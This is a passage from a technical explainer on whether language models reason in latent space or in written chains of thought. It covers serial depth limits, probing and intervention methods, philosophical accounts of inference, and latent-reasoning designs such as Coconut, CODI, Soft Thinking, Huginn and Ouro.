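# Reasoning as a path through latent space, compared with chain of thought, search and retrieval in language models

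## What latent space, chain of thought, search and retrieval mean

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. The model turns each piece of text into a long list of numbers, and the *latent space* is the space of all values those lists can take. Researchers disagree about where the reasoning happens when a model works out an answer. Some locate it in the changing lists of numbers, which trace a path through latent space. Others locate it in the *chain of thought*, the intermediate text that a model writes and then reads back before it answers. Still others point to search or retrieval. *Search* means generating several candidate steps or solutions, scoring them, and keeping, extending or dropping them. *Retrieval* means fetching stored items that resemble the question.

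A directed graph is a set of points with one-way links between them. A small example problem is to find which of F and G can be reached from A in a graph with the links A→B, A→C, B→D, C→E, E→G and H→F. The path A→C→E→G reaches G, but no path from A reaches F, because the only link into F comes from H and no link leads to H.

A model using a chain of thought would write out a route: "A links to B and C. B leads only to D, which is a dead end. C leads to E, and E leads to G. Nothing leads to H, so F can't be reached." The model can use each sentence it has written as it produces the next.

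A search procedure keeps a list of partial routes instead. It starts with A–B and A–C, extends them to A–B–D and A–C–E, drops A–B–D because no link leaves D, and extends the remaining route to G. Showing that F can't be reached takes longer than finding G, because the procedure has to continue until it has no routes left to extend.

Retrieval would find a solved problem with the same structure, perhaps one about one-way streets, and reuse its answer. This works only if the two problems match in the details that determine the answer. A graph with one extra link, from G to H, looks almost identical, but it has a route from A to F.

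A model working purely in latent space would write nothing before its answer. It would hold a vector (a list of numbers) that at first represents A. Each update would change the vector to represent points one link further on, and after the third update those points would include G.

In practice the methods mix. A chain of thought that tries one option, gives up and goes back to try another is a search carried out in text, and a remembered example can supply the first steps of a chain.

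### From text to vectors and back

Language models read text as *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. Most English tokens are close to whole words, but words in other languages break into more tokens. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives a German title of 12 words that comes to 27 tokens. The model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. In the textbook's running example, a model given "So long and thanks for" assigns "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. The program draws one token at random, weighted by these probabilities, then appends it to the text and runs the model again. If it draws "all", the probability of "the" in the next run is 0.77. This loop, called *next-token generation*, produces everything a model writes, including chains of thought.

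To compute those probabilities, the model first replaces each token with its *embedding*, a vector learned in training. The original transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, used 512 numbers per token. These numbers fix a point in a 512-dimensional space, just as two numbers fix a point on a map. Tokens with related meanings tend to lie near each other in this space, so "sweet" is closer to "honey" than to "soup".

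The vectors then pass through a stack of *layers*. In an earlier draft of the textbook, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) put the height of the stack at anything from 12 layers to 96 or more. The vector that a model holds at one layer and one token position is a *hidden state*, and each layer changes it in two ways. *Attention* brings in information from the current and earlier positions, as a weighted sum in which the better-matching positions count for more. In "The chicken didn't cross the road because it", the vector for "it" draws heavily on those for "chicken" and "road", either of which the pronoun might turn out to mean. A *feed-forward network* then transforms the vector at each position separately. Both parts add their result to the existing vector and do not overwrite it. Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*,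 write the update as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{feed-forward}}$$

where $h_\ell$ is the hidden state after layer $\ell$. Interpretability researchers call this running sum the *residual stream*, a perspective that *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) adopts throughout. After the last layer, $L$, the model turns the hidden state at the final position into probabilities:

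$$p(\text{next token}) = \text{softmax}(W_U \, \text{LN}(h_L))$$

LN rescales the vector, the matrix $W_U$ assigns a score to every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities. The whole computation from embeddings to probabilities is called a *forward pass*.

### Why one forward pass has a fixed serial depth

A forward pass involves an enormous amount of arithmetic, most of it done in parallel, but its *serial depth*, the number of computing steps that must happen one after another, is limited. Layer 20 cannot start on a position until layer 19 has finished with it, and the designers choose the number of layers before training begins, so a harder question gets no extra layers. Reaching G from A takes three links, which a deep model can easily follow in one pass. Following a route of ten thousand links one by one takes ten thousand steps in order.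 Faster procedures join stretches of the route in parallel, but the known ones still need more rounds as the route gets longer.

Counting layers is a rough measure, because one layer contains many operations. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) break the network down into simple operations on at most two numbers each and measure the longest chain of them. Adding up $n$ numbers, for example, has a depth of about $\log_2 n$, since a computer can add them in pairs, then add those sums in pairs, and so on. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, they calculate an upper bound of $11{,}322 + 20 \log_2 T$ steps for a text of $T$ tokens. Doubling the text adds only 20 steps to more than 11,000, so calling the depth "fixed" is a slight but harmless simplification. The true depth could be lower than this bound, because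 nobody has shown that a shallower circuit for the same function is impossible.

Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give a general approximation for a standard transformer with $L$ layers, vectors of $d$ numbers and a text of $S$ tokens:

$$\text{depth} \approx (17 + \lceil \log_2 S \rceil + 4\lceil \log_2 d \rceil) \times L$$

Depth grows in proportion to the number of layers, but only logarithmically with width and text length. With vectors of 4,000 numbers, lengthening the text from one token to a billion less than doubles the depth. Among open models that write a chain of thought, Sheffield and colleagues find none deeper than 17,000 steps.

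A model can get around this limit by writing. Its hidden states form a grid, with a column for each token position and a row for each layer. Information moves up a column from layer to layer, or across to later columns through attention, but never down. Only the token the model has just produced gets from the top layer back to the bottom, where it enters the next forward pass as an embedding. A thousand written tokens therefore allow a thousand passes in sequence, each building on the results of the last. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) states that a task that needs more serial depth than one pass provides has to send its intermediate computation out into text. Each token carries back much less information than the hidden state that produced it, because a vector of thousands of numbers is reduced to a single vocabulary item. Later positions can still read the earlier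 hidden states through attention, but only from layers above the ones that hold them.

### Three different things called a path

*The Latent Space* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines latent space as the whole family of hidden-state spaces in a model, and says that a sequence of tokens maps to a trajectory through it. Authors in this literature usually use the words "trajectory" and "path", which they apply to at least three kinds of movement.

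One is movement across layers, up a single column of the grid. *Uncovering Uncertainty in Transformer Inference* (2024) describes the residual stream this way, as a path through token embedding space in which every layer shifts the vector a little. Lombardo and colleagues studied eight models of between 1 and 32 billion parameters, training a separate readout at each layer to predict the model's next token. In the larger models, the readout's top prediction after the first layer was right at about 20 per cent of positions, out of a vocabulary of around 100,000 tokens. Over roughly the first fifth of the layers, that share rose to 35 per cent. The middle layers, about 59 per cent of the total on average, mainly narrowed down the candidates, and the last fifth put the chosen token into a form that the output step can use. All this movement serves to predict one token, which may be a word as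 simple as "the", so a path across layers need not be a line of reasoning.

A path can run across token positions. *The Geometry of Thought* (2026) defines a reasoning trajectory as the series of final-layer hidden states at successive tokens while the model writes a chain of thought. *Reasoning emerges from constrained inference manifolds in large language models* (2026) defines one such series for every layer, so a model with 40 layers traces 40 paths as it writes. *Geometric Latent Reasoning Induces Shorter Generations in LLMs* (2026) instead treats the sequence of the written tokens' embeddings as a trajectory.

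A model that reasons in writing also moves through latent space. When it writes "A leads to C, C leads to E, E leads to G", it produces one hidden state per token at every layer, so a longer text makes a longer path. The dispute is over whether the text or the path contains the intermediate conclusions, and whether the answer would stay the same if only one of them changed.

The remaining kind of movement exists only in models designed for it. Such a model can run the same block of layers several times before producing a token (*recurrent depth*), or feed a vector back in as the next input without turning it into a word (a *continuous thought*). *Reasoning Beyond Language* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) classes these designs as vertical if they add computation across layers and horizontal if they add unwritten steps along the sequence. Both raise the limit on how much serial computation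 a model can do without writing it out. By Sheffield and colleagues' count, looping the entire stack $k$ times multiplies the depth by $k$, and a thousand continuous thoughts multiply it by a thousand.

### Probes, interventions and matched compute

Text and hidden states normally change together, so watching a model solve problems reveals little about which one matters. Researchers have repeatedly used three experimental tools to try to separate them.

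A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to read a piece of information from hidden states. For example, before the model has written anything, a probe trained on thousands of small graphs could tell whether G is reachable from A. The layer-by-layer readouts of Lombardo and colleagues are a similar kind of method. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the model may not use it, so Wang (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, treats probe results alone as suggestive evidence.

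An *intervention* is a deliberate change to a hidden state or a written step, made to see whether the answer changes. A researcher could change the written line "C leads to E" to "C leads to D", let the model continue, and check whether it still answers G. The usual interventions on hidden states are *ablation*, which removes a component to test whether the answer depends on it, and *patching*, which copies in a hidden state from another run to test whether that state is enough to produce the other run's answer. Any disruption can make an answer wrong, so a careful experiment also makes a control change, such as patching in something random, and compares the two effects.

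*Matched compute* is a comparison in which every method gets the same amount of computation. If a model solves more graph problems after writing 200 tokens of reasoning than after writing none, a matched test would replace the empty condition with 200 tokens of meaningless filler. Equal token counts are not always a fair match, because a search may also use computation to score routes, and a latent method may use it for extra passes. Wang's experiments measure compute for every method as a weighted sum of generation steps, calls to a checker or an outside tool, new branches and interventions on hidden states.

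### Four claims about where the reasoning is

On the latent-path view, hidden states carry the intermediate conclusions, and the written text is at best a partial report of them. On the written-steps view, the reasoning happens in the text, and the hidden states matter mainly because they produce it. A third view holds that the gains come from searching more possibilities or computing for longer, and that it matters less whether this happens in text or in hidden states. Wang presents these three as rival hypotheses. The retrieval view, which is not one of Wang's three, holds that models match a problem to stored material and adapt it, so that much of what looks like reasoning is recall.

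Wang's hypotheses use "primarily" or "most", so they allow for mixtures, and a single success for one method refutes none of the others. But they lead to different predictions about the graph problem. If the written steps matter most, corrupting the line about C and E should harm the answer more than disturbing the hidden states while leaving the text intact. The latent-path view predicts the reverse. If extra computation explains the gain, using the same amount of computation in another way should produce most of that gain. If the model is relying on recall, its accuracy should fall on graphs unlike any it has encountered, even when they have no more points and links than this one.

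## The view that the path through latent space is the reasoning

People who hold the latent-path view look for a language model's reasoning in its vectors, because the model does all its computing in them. Yu and colleagues call latent space "machine-native". They say most tokens in a chain of thought keep the text grammatical and on topic but add little to the solution, yet each one requires a full forward pass. A model that stayed in latent space would avoid generating these tokens and would not lose information by turning vectors into tokens.

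This argument supports vectors as a medium for reasoning, but a model could have a good medium available and still reason in text. Wang argues that current models already reason in latent space, in a position paper urging the field to adopt that view. The paper mainly reinterprets other researchers' experiments, and adds some new ones.

### Three hypotheses and how to tell them apart

Wang's latent hypothesis concerns only hidden states that carry "intermediate task-relevant commitments", such as a state that represents having reached E in the graph problem. These states may be spread over many layers and positions. The hypothesis has two rivals, and the three lead to different predictions.

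| Hypothesis | What carries the reasoning | What experiments should find |
|---|---|---|
| Latent path | Hidden states that hold intermediate conclusions | The model often settles on an answer before it writes the relevant step, or without writing it. Changing hidden states alters the reasoning even when the text is missing or misleading. |
| Written text | The meaning of the visible steps | Changing a written step has the strongest effect on the answer. The model settles on an answer when the text gets there. |
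| Generic serial compute | No particular medium | Equal amounts of extra computation bring most of the gain in any format. Something meaningless can often replace the text if it uses as much computation. |

Wang argues that most published experiments cannot separate the three hypotheses. Wang proposes running the model under six conditions: unchanged, with a meaningful change to the written steps, with an irrelevant change of equal length, with a targeted change to a hidden state, with a sham change to a hidden state, and with extra computation alone. Researchers should also decide beforehand which results would count against the hypothesis they favour.

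According to Wang, the latent hypothesis would be weaker, and might be overturned, if carefully matched experiments repeatedly showed that changing the text affects answers more than changing hidden states does, or that extra computation alone recovers the gains researchers now credit to latent states. Wang offers the hypothesis as a default with known exceptions. The text can matter most when a task forces the model to work through an explicit written plan, and the amount of computation can matter most when success depends on trying many candidates.

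Wang's tests on three open models fit this pattern. With equal compute, methods that act on hidden states did best on grade-school arithmetic problems, by 1.9 percentage points over the runner-up. Methods that rely on written steps won by 2.3 points on questions that combine facts from several documents, and search-like methods won by 3.4 points on competition mathematics. No method clearly won on programming tasks. The margins are small, and the set-up accounts for part of the pattern. The written plan controlled retrieval in the multi-document task, and the competition problems came with a checker for ranking candidate answers, so text and search had advantages there that they lacked on the arithmetic. A default with exceptions is also hard to refute, because anyone can count a contrary result as another exception. Wang similarly objects that the compute hypothesis can explain almost any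 gain after the fact.

### Earlier systems that took steps in vector space

The idea that vectors can represent a chain of steps is older than today's language models. In *Traversing Knowledge Graphs in Vector Space*, Guu, Miller and Liang (2015) worked with databases of facts such as Freebase, in which labelled links join people, places and other entities. They wanted to answer questions that require following several links, such as where Tad Lincoln's parents lived, even when some of the links were missing.

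An exact version of their method solves the graph problem. The starting vector has eight entries, one per point, with a 1 for A and 0 everywhere else. A matrix $W$ records the links, with a 1 wherever one point links to another. Multiplying the vector by $W$ moves it one link on, so the 1s sit at B and C after one multiplication, at D and E after two, and at G alone after three. A database has several kinds of link, so each relation $r$ gets its own matrix. The score of a candidate answer $t$ to a question that starts from $s$ is then

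$$\text{score}(t) = x_s^\top W_{r_1} W_{r_2} \cdots W_{r_k}\, x_t$$

which counts the routes from $s$ to $t$ along those relations.

The Freebase sample had 75,043 entities. Guu and colleagues replaced the exact vectors with much shorter ones, which the system learned along with the matrices. Short vectors force the system to generalise, so it can guess missing links, but they also introduce a small error at every step. A system trained only on single links did badly at chaining them because the errors built up. Guu and colleagues therefore trained it on whole routes as well, which let it answer questions of up to five links.

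Each score is the average percentage of wrong candidates that the correct answer outranked. On Freebase questions whose links had all appeared in training, the matrix system trained on single links scored 49.3 per cent, no better than chance. Training on routes raised this to 82.1 per cent. Where every route to the answer had at least one missing link, route training raised the score from 49.4 to 70.6 per cent. Even after route training, only 42.1 per cent of correct answers on Freebase ranked in the top ten.

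Lee, Szegedy and colleagues (2019), in *Mathematical Reasoning in Latent Space*, tried something similar with formulas. Each step was a rewrite, which uses a theorem to replace part of a formula with something equal to it. The theorem $x^2 = x \cdot x$ turns $3^2 = z$ into $3 \cdot 3 = z$. HOL Light, a program for building formal proofs, performs such rewrites exactly. Lee and colleagues trained one network to turn a formula into a vector of 1,024 numbers and predict from it whether a given theorem could rewrite the formula. They trained a second to predict the vector of the rewritten formula, and a third to translate between the first two networks' vector spaces. They then fed each predicted vector back in to run up to four rewrites in a row without producing the intermediate formulas.

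Lee and colleagues checked the predictions by carrying out the same rewrites in HOL Light and measuring how well the predicted vector still indicated which theorems could rewrite the true final formula. After four steps the predictions were significantly worse than after one, but much better than predictions from the vector of a random theorem. The networks had trained only on theorems from the original database, never on rewritten formulas or sequences of steps. But knowing which theorems apply to a formula is much less than knowing the formula itself, and they did not convert the vectors back into formulas.

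In both systems, the vectors carried the results from step to step, but nothing in latent space determined which step to take. In one, the questions listed the relations to follow, and in the other, the experimenters picked the rewrites at random.

### Evidence from people who reason without language

If people can reason without language, reasoning in general does not require words. *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson, 2024) reviews the evidence that they can. Understanding and producing spoken or written language engages a network of areas in the brain's left hemisphere. Some people with severe aphasia, a loss of language through brain damage, have trouble with both words and grammar but can still solve mathematical problems, reason about causes, and work out what another person believes. In scans of healthy people, the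 language areas are largely inactive during mathematics, formal logic and the reading of computer code, while other areas respond. Conversely, some people with brain damage have full command of language but reason poorly. Fedorenko and colleagues know of no tested form of thought that needs the language network, though they allow that someone may yet find one. Watumull, in *Language Is a “Quite Useless” Tool*, rejects their conclusion and holds that language creates thoughts, primarily for communicating with oneself.

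Even if Fedorenko and colleagues are right, only part of the argument applies to language models. It undermines the assumption that complex reasoning has to take place in natural language, but thought without language may still use symbols. People can reduce nine objects to the numeral "9" without drawing on the brain's language areas, and Fedorenko and colleagues leave open whether human thought uses symbols, distributed patterns of activity, or both. A chain of thought written entirely in equations might therefore count as non-linguistic, so the brain evidence doesn't favour vectors over every kind of writing.

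A person can think silently for minutes, whereas a standard transformer has to output a token after every forward pass. A transformer is also not designed with a separate language area, so the same stack of layers produces both the grammar of a sentence and any reasoning behind it.

### The triviality objection and four conditions

The weakest version of the latent-path view says that engineers can build systems whose latent paths solve problems, which Guu and colleagues and Lee and colleagues showed on a small scale. Wang defends a stronger version, that latent paths produce the answers in ordinary language models, which nobody designed to work this way. Success in a purpose-built system is poor evidence for the stronger version. In Guu and colleagues' system, the current vector is the only thing that passes from one step to the next, so the answer has to depend on it. An ordinary model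 can also pass results forward in its own text, and only experiments can show whether it relies on the text or the latent path.

The strongest version of this view is that reasoning consists in moving along a path through latent space. The title of Wang's paper suggests this, but Wang recommends latent states only as the default object of study and draws no universal conclusion about what reasoning is.

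One objection to this strongest version is that it is trivial, because every running program passes through a series of internal states and so traces a path through the space of its possible states. The annotated reading list *Dynamics in Cognitive Science* credits a book by Marco Giunti with the general point that all computational systems are dynamical systems, meaning systems whose state changes over time according to a rule. Even a program that solves the graph problem by looking it up in a table of stored answers traces a path. Having a path therefore can't explain why one model solves the problem and another fails. Wang's restriction to states that carry intermediate conclusions is a good reply if researchers can tell which states those are.

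Four conditions would give the claim content. For the graph problem, they are:

1. Researchers can read intermediate results from the states. Partway through, a probe finds B and C, and later D and E.
2. The results appear in a sensible order. B and C come before D and E, and G comes last.
3. Changing a result changes the answer as predicted. If a researcher replaces the state for "D and E" with the state for "H", the model should answer F, because the only link from H leads there.
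4. The process works on new problems. Given a graph with an extra link from G to H, the model should find that F is now within reach.

The program with the stored answers has no intermediate results to read, and it fails on any graph missing from its table. Requiring order excludes a model that works out the intermediate points only after it has reached G. Requiring a specific new answer excludes information that is present but unused, as well as interventions that merely damage the model.

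Guu and colleagues' work does fairly well by this measure. They scored the vector after every link, found that training on routes kept the intermediate answers accurate for longer, and tested the system on questions absent from its training. But one of their designs, TransE, can't account for the order of relations, because it represents each relation as a displacement and adds it to the current vector. "The employer of X's mother" and "the mother of X's employer" therefore lead to the same point. TransE still had the best average rankings of all the systems they tried once it was trained on routes, so a good score at the end of a path is weak evidence about the steps along it.

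Wang's five tests for a latent state overlap with these conditions. The state must predict the answer before the decisive written step appears. Removing it must hurt performance, copying it into a failed run must improve the result, and these effects must clearly exceed those of sham changes. Keeping the state while corrupting the text must also do less damage than keeping the text while removing the state. These are mostly tests of causation, so a state could pass all five by holding only an early guess at the final answer, with no trace of C or E on the way to G. Such a result would show that the text did not control the answer, but it would leave open whether the latent path had any steps.

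### Whether such a path amounts to inference

An ordinary long-division program meets all four conditions. Its partial results are readable and come in order, changing one changes the answer predictably, and it works on numbers it has never handled. Few people would say that the program reasons, so a philosopher can object that the conditions identify orderly computation but not what makes a computation reasoning.

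Boghossian (2012) argues in *What is inference?* that inferring a conclusion requires more than having beliefs that cause it. Someone who remembers that it rained last night, and knows that rain wets the streets, concludes that the streets are wet, and these beliefs cause the conclusion. But a habitually depressed person's thought "I am having so much fun" may regularly trigger another about how much suffering there is, without the person inferring one from the other. In a real inference, Boghossian argues, the thinker takes the premises to support the conclusion and draws the conclusion for that reason, which he calls the Taking Condition. An intervention on hidden states shows only that one state causes another, so it cannot by itself show that a model meets this condition.

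Boghossian (2018), in *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference*, goes further and excludes machines. Inference in his sense is something a thinker does, controls and answers for, and people do not hold machines responsible for their reasoning, though they may hold those who design, build or use them responsible. This counts equally against saying that a model's reasoning consists in a latent path and saying that it consists in written steps. Boghossian treats a person's "so" before a conclusion as a sign of taking the premises to support it, but his reason for excluding machines still applies to a machine that writes "so".

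Other philosophers require less for inference. Smithies, in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, argues that the condition cannot explain all the inferential knowledge people ordinarily think they have, and that an account of inference can do without it. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017), in *Inferential Transitions*, count quick, unconscious steps as inference. They cite an experiment in which people read a statement of the form "if p then q" and then saw either p or q for 50 milliseconds, too briefly to notice it. Seeing p primed them for q, but seeing q did not prime them for p. This one-way effect is what one would expect if they were following a rule of logic and not just linking two ideas.

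Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum hold that an inference follows a logical rule whatever the subject matter, and that it responds to evidence. Someone who learns that bananas are really red will stop inferring that something is yellow because it is a banana, whereas a mere association between the two ideas would remain. Their account suggests a stricter version of the demand for new problems. A latent path would have to follow the same form of argument across unrelated subjects, and a fact in the prompt that contradicts the training data should change the conclusion. They also require representations to have parts, as a sentence has words. Guu and colleagues' system probably falls short here, since its vectors have no obvious parts and each of its matrices stands for one particular relation, such as "parents", rather than a rule of logic.

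The dynamical view of cognition suggests that the conditions may be too strict. In *The dynamical hypothesis in cognitive science*, van Gelder (1998) proposes that cognitive agents are dynamical systems, and defends this as an open empirical hypothesis that competes with the standard computational one. His best-known illustration is the Watt governor, which keeps a steam engine at a constant speed by closing the steam valve as the flywheel speeds up and opening it as the wheel slows down. The governor adjusts the valve continuously, with no separate stages of measuring the speed, calculating a correction and applying it. If thinking worked like this, a system could think well without the readable, sensibly ordered intermediate results that the conditions require.

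Hutson (2021), in *Representation in Dynamical Systems*, argues that a dynamical system can represent things in the world through patterns in its motion, such as chaotic attractors, though not in the way a digital computer does. A researcher who probed such a system for "D and E" might find nothing, even if the path did all the reasoning. The researcher could still fairly require that changing the state changes the answer predictably, and that the process works on new problems. Without those requirements, the description of the path as reasoning fits the governor, the spell-checker and the language model equally well.

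## How models are built to reason without writing

Guu and colleagues worked on databases and Lee and colleagues on formulas, and neither group's system had to choose a step. Since 2024, several groups have built or adapted full language models that work through their own intermediate steps without writing them down. The designs differ mainly in what the model carries from one step to the next and in how the builders train the steps, since nobody can supply correct versions of them.

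### Coconut: feeding the last hidden state back in

*Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) describes Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought". Coconut skips the token that an ordinary model samples between forward passes and instead uses the final hidden state at the latest position as the next input embedding. The model first normalises this vector so that it isn't too large to serve as an input.

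A Coconut model has two modes. In language mode it works like any other language model. A special marker placed right after the question switches it into latent mode, and another marker switches it back. If the opening marker stands at position $i$, the inputs up to a later position $t$ in latent mode are

$$E_t = [\,e(x_1), \dots, e(x_i),\; h_i,\; h_{i+1}, \dots, h_{t-1}\,]$$

where $e(x_j)$ is the embedding of token $x_j$ and $h_j$ is the final hidden state at position $j$. After the closing marker the inputs are token embeddings again. The answer can still draw on the continuous thoughts, because later positions attend to them as they would to written tokens.

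Hao and colleagues tried two ways of placing the closing marker. One used a small classifier on each thought to detect when to stop, and the other gave every question the same number of thoughts. Both worked about equally well, so most of their experiments used the fixed number, which gives an easy question as many thoughts as a hard one.

Training starts from written chains of thought and removes them one step at a time. At stage $k$, Hao and colleagues replace the first $k$ written steps with $k \times c$ continuous thoughts, where $c$ is the number of thoughts per step. For the graph problem, with $c = 1$, the training text after the question would change like this:

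| Stage | What follows the question |
|---|---|
| 0 | A links to C. C links to E. E links to G. Answer: G |
| 1 | (thought) C links to E. E links to G. Answer: G |
| 2 | (thought) (thought) E links to G. Answer: G |
| 3 | (thought) (thought) (thought) Answer: G |

The loss, the number that training tries to reduce, counts only errors in the remaining text, so the first thought doesn't have to represent C. Hao and colleagues point out that the thought only has to make the following text easier to predict, not compress the sentence it replaces. It could represent B and C together, or something nobody would recognise as a step.

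Training on logic problems with up to six steps used one thought per step and six stages after the initial one. Training on grade-school arithmetic used two thoughts per step and three stages after the initial one, then a last stage that kept the six thoughts and deleted any remaining text from longer solutions.

The staged training schedule was essential. When Hao and colleagues trained a model on the final stage from the start, with no written steps in its training, it did no better than a model trained to answer immediately. So although the finished model writes no chain of thought, training it this way requires problems that already have written step-by-step solutions.

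### CODI: learning from a written chain in one stage

Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *CODI*, attribute Coconut's remaining weaknesses to its staged training, because a model that learns one stage badly, or forgets it, carries the errors into the next. They instead train a single model on two tasks at once, both starting from the same question. In the teacher task, the model learns to write the correct chain of thought and the answer. In the student task, it produces six continuous thoughts and learns to give the answer. Training one model to match another is called distillation, and CODI is self-distillation because the teacher and the student share all their weights.

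The two tasks meet at a single token. Both lead up to the answer with a phrase such as "The answer is:", and in the teacher task the hidden state at the colon can draw on the whole written chain through attention. CODI pulls the student's hidden state at the colon towards the teacher's at every layer:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KD}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{l=1}^{M} \left|\,\text{sg}[h^l_{\text{teacher}}] - h^l_{\text{student}}\right|$$

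Here $M$ is the number of layers, and sg ("stop gradient") holds the teacher's state fixed, so this term changes only the student's state. The full loss is a weighted sum of this term and the errors on the two tasks.

Shen and colleagues argue that a written chain of reasoning approximately adds a shift to the state the model would otherwise have had at the colon. A student that reproduces this shift has picked up the chain's effect on the answer, so matching that one token may be enough.

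Shen and colleagues delete the last step, which produces the answer, from the training chains. If the teacher's chain kept that step, the model could take a shortcut and copy the result from it to the colon. The state at the colon would then hold a number with no trace of the working.

CODI gives the student a target for its state at the colon, but none for the six thoughts before it. If that state were right, the loss would not penalize the student even if five of the thoughts did nothing useful.

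### Soft Thinking: mixing word embeddings without training

Soft Thinking changes how a program runs a model and leaves the model itself alone. Zhang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Thinking*, let the model compute its probabilities for the next token as usual, but do not draw a token. They average the embeddings of the vocabulary, each weighted by its probability:

$$\tilde{e}_{\text{next}} = \sum_{k} p_k\, e(k)$$

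If the model gives "B" a probability of 0.6 and "C" 0.4, the next input is $0.6\,e(\text{B}) + 0.4\,e(\text{C})$. This vector is a *superposition*, a weighted sum that holds several candidates at once. In practice, the program first drops the improbable tokens and rescales the remaining probabilities. *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners* (2025) describes the same procedure but calls the probabilities a "soft token" and the averaged embedding a "soft input".

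Zhang and colleagues had a practical reason for not feeding back hidden states as Coconut does. Models with fewer than 7 billion parameters typically use the same matrix to embed tokens and to score them at the output, so training can align final hidden states with input embeddings. Larger models usually use two separate matrices, so their final hidden states are unlike the inputs the first layer has learned to process. Zhang and colleagues report that this gap is hard to close even with extensive retraining. An average of embeddings at least stays within the region the embeddings span.

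They also offer a mathematical justification. A model that samples its chain of thought could write any of an enormous number of chains, and the overall probability of an answer is an average over all of them. Let $f(v)$ be the probability of the answer when the vector $v$ is the first input after the question. For the first token alone, the approximation is then

$$\sum_k p_k\, f\big(e(k)\big) \;\approx\; f\Big(\sum_k p_k\, e(k)\Big)$$

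The left side runs the model once for every possible token and averages the results, while the right side averages the tokens first and runs the model once. Replacing the left side with the right at every step reduces the tree of chains to one sequence of mixtures. The two sides would be equal if the answer's probability changed linearly with the input, but a transformer is far from linear. The formula shows what the mixtures are meant to approximate but doesn't bound the error.

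The silent phase ends when the most probable next token is the one that marks the end of thinking, after which the model writes its answer in ordinary tokens. Because the model never encountered mixtures in training, a long series of them can make it break down and repeat itself. Zhang and colleagues guard against this with a rule they call Cold Stop, which uses the entropy of the probabilities:

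$$H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$$

Entropy is high when the model spreads probability across several tokens and low when it puts most of the probability on one. Two equally likely tokens give an entropy of 0.69, while a 99-to-1 split gives 0.06. Once entropy stays below a threshold for a set number of consecutive steps, the program inserts the end marker.

### Huginn: running the same layers again

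Coconut, CODI and Soft Thinking all add unwritten steps along the sequence. Models with recurrent depth add them at a single position instead.

Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, built a model of this kind with 3.5 billion parameters, named Huginn. It has three parts. A *prelude* $P$ of two layers encodes the input, a *core* $R$ of four layers runs in a loop, and a *coda* $C$ of two layers turns the result into probabilities:

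$$e = P(x), \qquad s_0 \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I), \qquad s_{i+1} = R(e, s_i), \qquad p = C(s_r)$$

The state $s_0$ is random noise, and $r$ is the number of loops. With 32 loops, the model's eight layers give an effective depth of $2 + 4 \times 32 + 2 = 132$ layers.

The core receives the encoded input $e$ on every loop, along with the state from the previous loop. Geiping and colleagues compare this to gradient descent, which looks for the lowest point of a function by taking repeated small steps downhill. Each step requires both the current position and the function, which determines which way is downhill. Starting from a random state trains the model to settle on the same result wherever it begins, a property called path independence.

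Huginn learned from ordinary text, about 800 billion tokens of it, by predicting the next token. For each small batch of text, the training program drew the number of loops at random:

$$\tau \sim \mathcal{N}\!\left(\log \bar{r} - \tfrac{1}{2}\sigma^2,\, \sigma\right), \qquad r \sim \text{Poisson}(e^{\tau}) + 1$$

with $\bar{r} = 32$ and $\sigma = \tfrac{1}{2}$ (this $\sigma$ is separate from the one for the starting noise). Most draws fall below 32, with an occasional much larger one. The model can't rely on a particular number of loops, so whoever runs it later can choose how many to use.

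To save memory, the program computes gradients, which determine how each weight should change, through only the last eight loops. A training step with a hundred loops therefore takes no more memory than one with eight. All the loops share weights, so a correction computed from the last eight also applies to the earlier loops.

The first two full-scale training runs failed. In the first, the hidden states at all positions became nearly identical, so the model could no longer distinguish the tokens. The second recovered from this problem, but its core learned not to use the state from the previous loop, and its predictions after 32 loops were no better than after one. Geiping and colleagues got the third run to work by changing the normalisation and lowering the learning rate. The second failure shows that a looped design doesn't guarantee that a model will make use of the loop.

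Huginn can also stop looping on its own. After each loop, the program uses the KL divergence to measure how far the new next-token probabilities differ from the previous loop's. Once the divergence falls below $5 \times 10^{-4}$, the model emits a token. Nobody trained Huginn to do this, yet on a standard set of exam questions across subjects, it needed on average 3.5 more loops for moral scenarios than for high-school mathematics. The rule detects when a prediction has nearly stopped changing, which may have little to do with how hard a person would find the question.

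Without extra training, Huginn can also start each token's loops from the previous token's final state instead of from noise. This saves one or two loops per token and carries an unwritten state from each token to the next, as in Coconut.

### Ouro: learning when to stop

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, loop the entire stack of layers. Their Ouro models have 1.4 billion parameters in 24 layers and 2.6 billion in 48, and run the stack up to four times. After each loop $t$, the model can make a prediction, and a small *exit gate* reads the hidden state and gives a probability $\lambda_t$ of stopping there if it hasn't stopped already. The overall probability of stopping at loop $t$ is

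$$p(t) = \lambda_t \prod_{j<t} (1 - \lambda_j)$$

and the last loop gets whatever probability is left. Suppose the gate gives 0.2, 0.5 and 0.5 after the first three loops. The probabilities of stopping at each of the four loops are then 0.2, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2. When Ouro generates text, it adds these up in order and stops as soon as the total reaches a threshold set by the user. A threshold of 0.5 stops it after the second loop, and 0.7 after the third.

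Where Huginn's training program draws one random number of loops per batch, Ouro's scores the prediction after every loop and weights the losses $\ell_t$ by the stopping probabilities:

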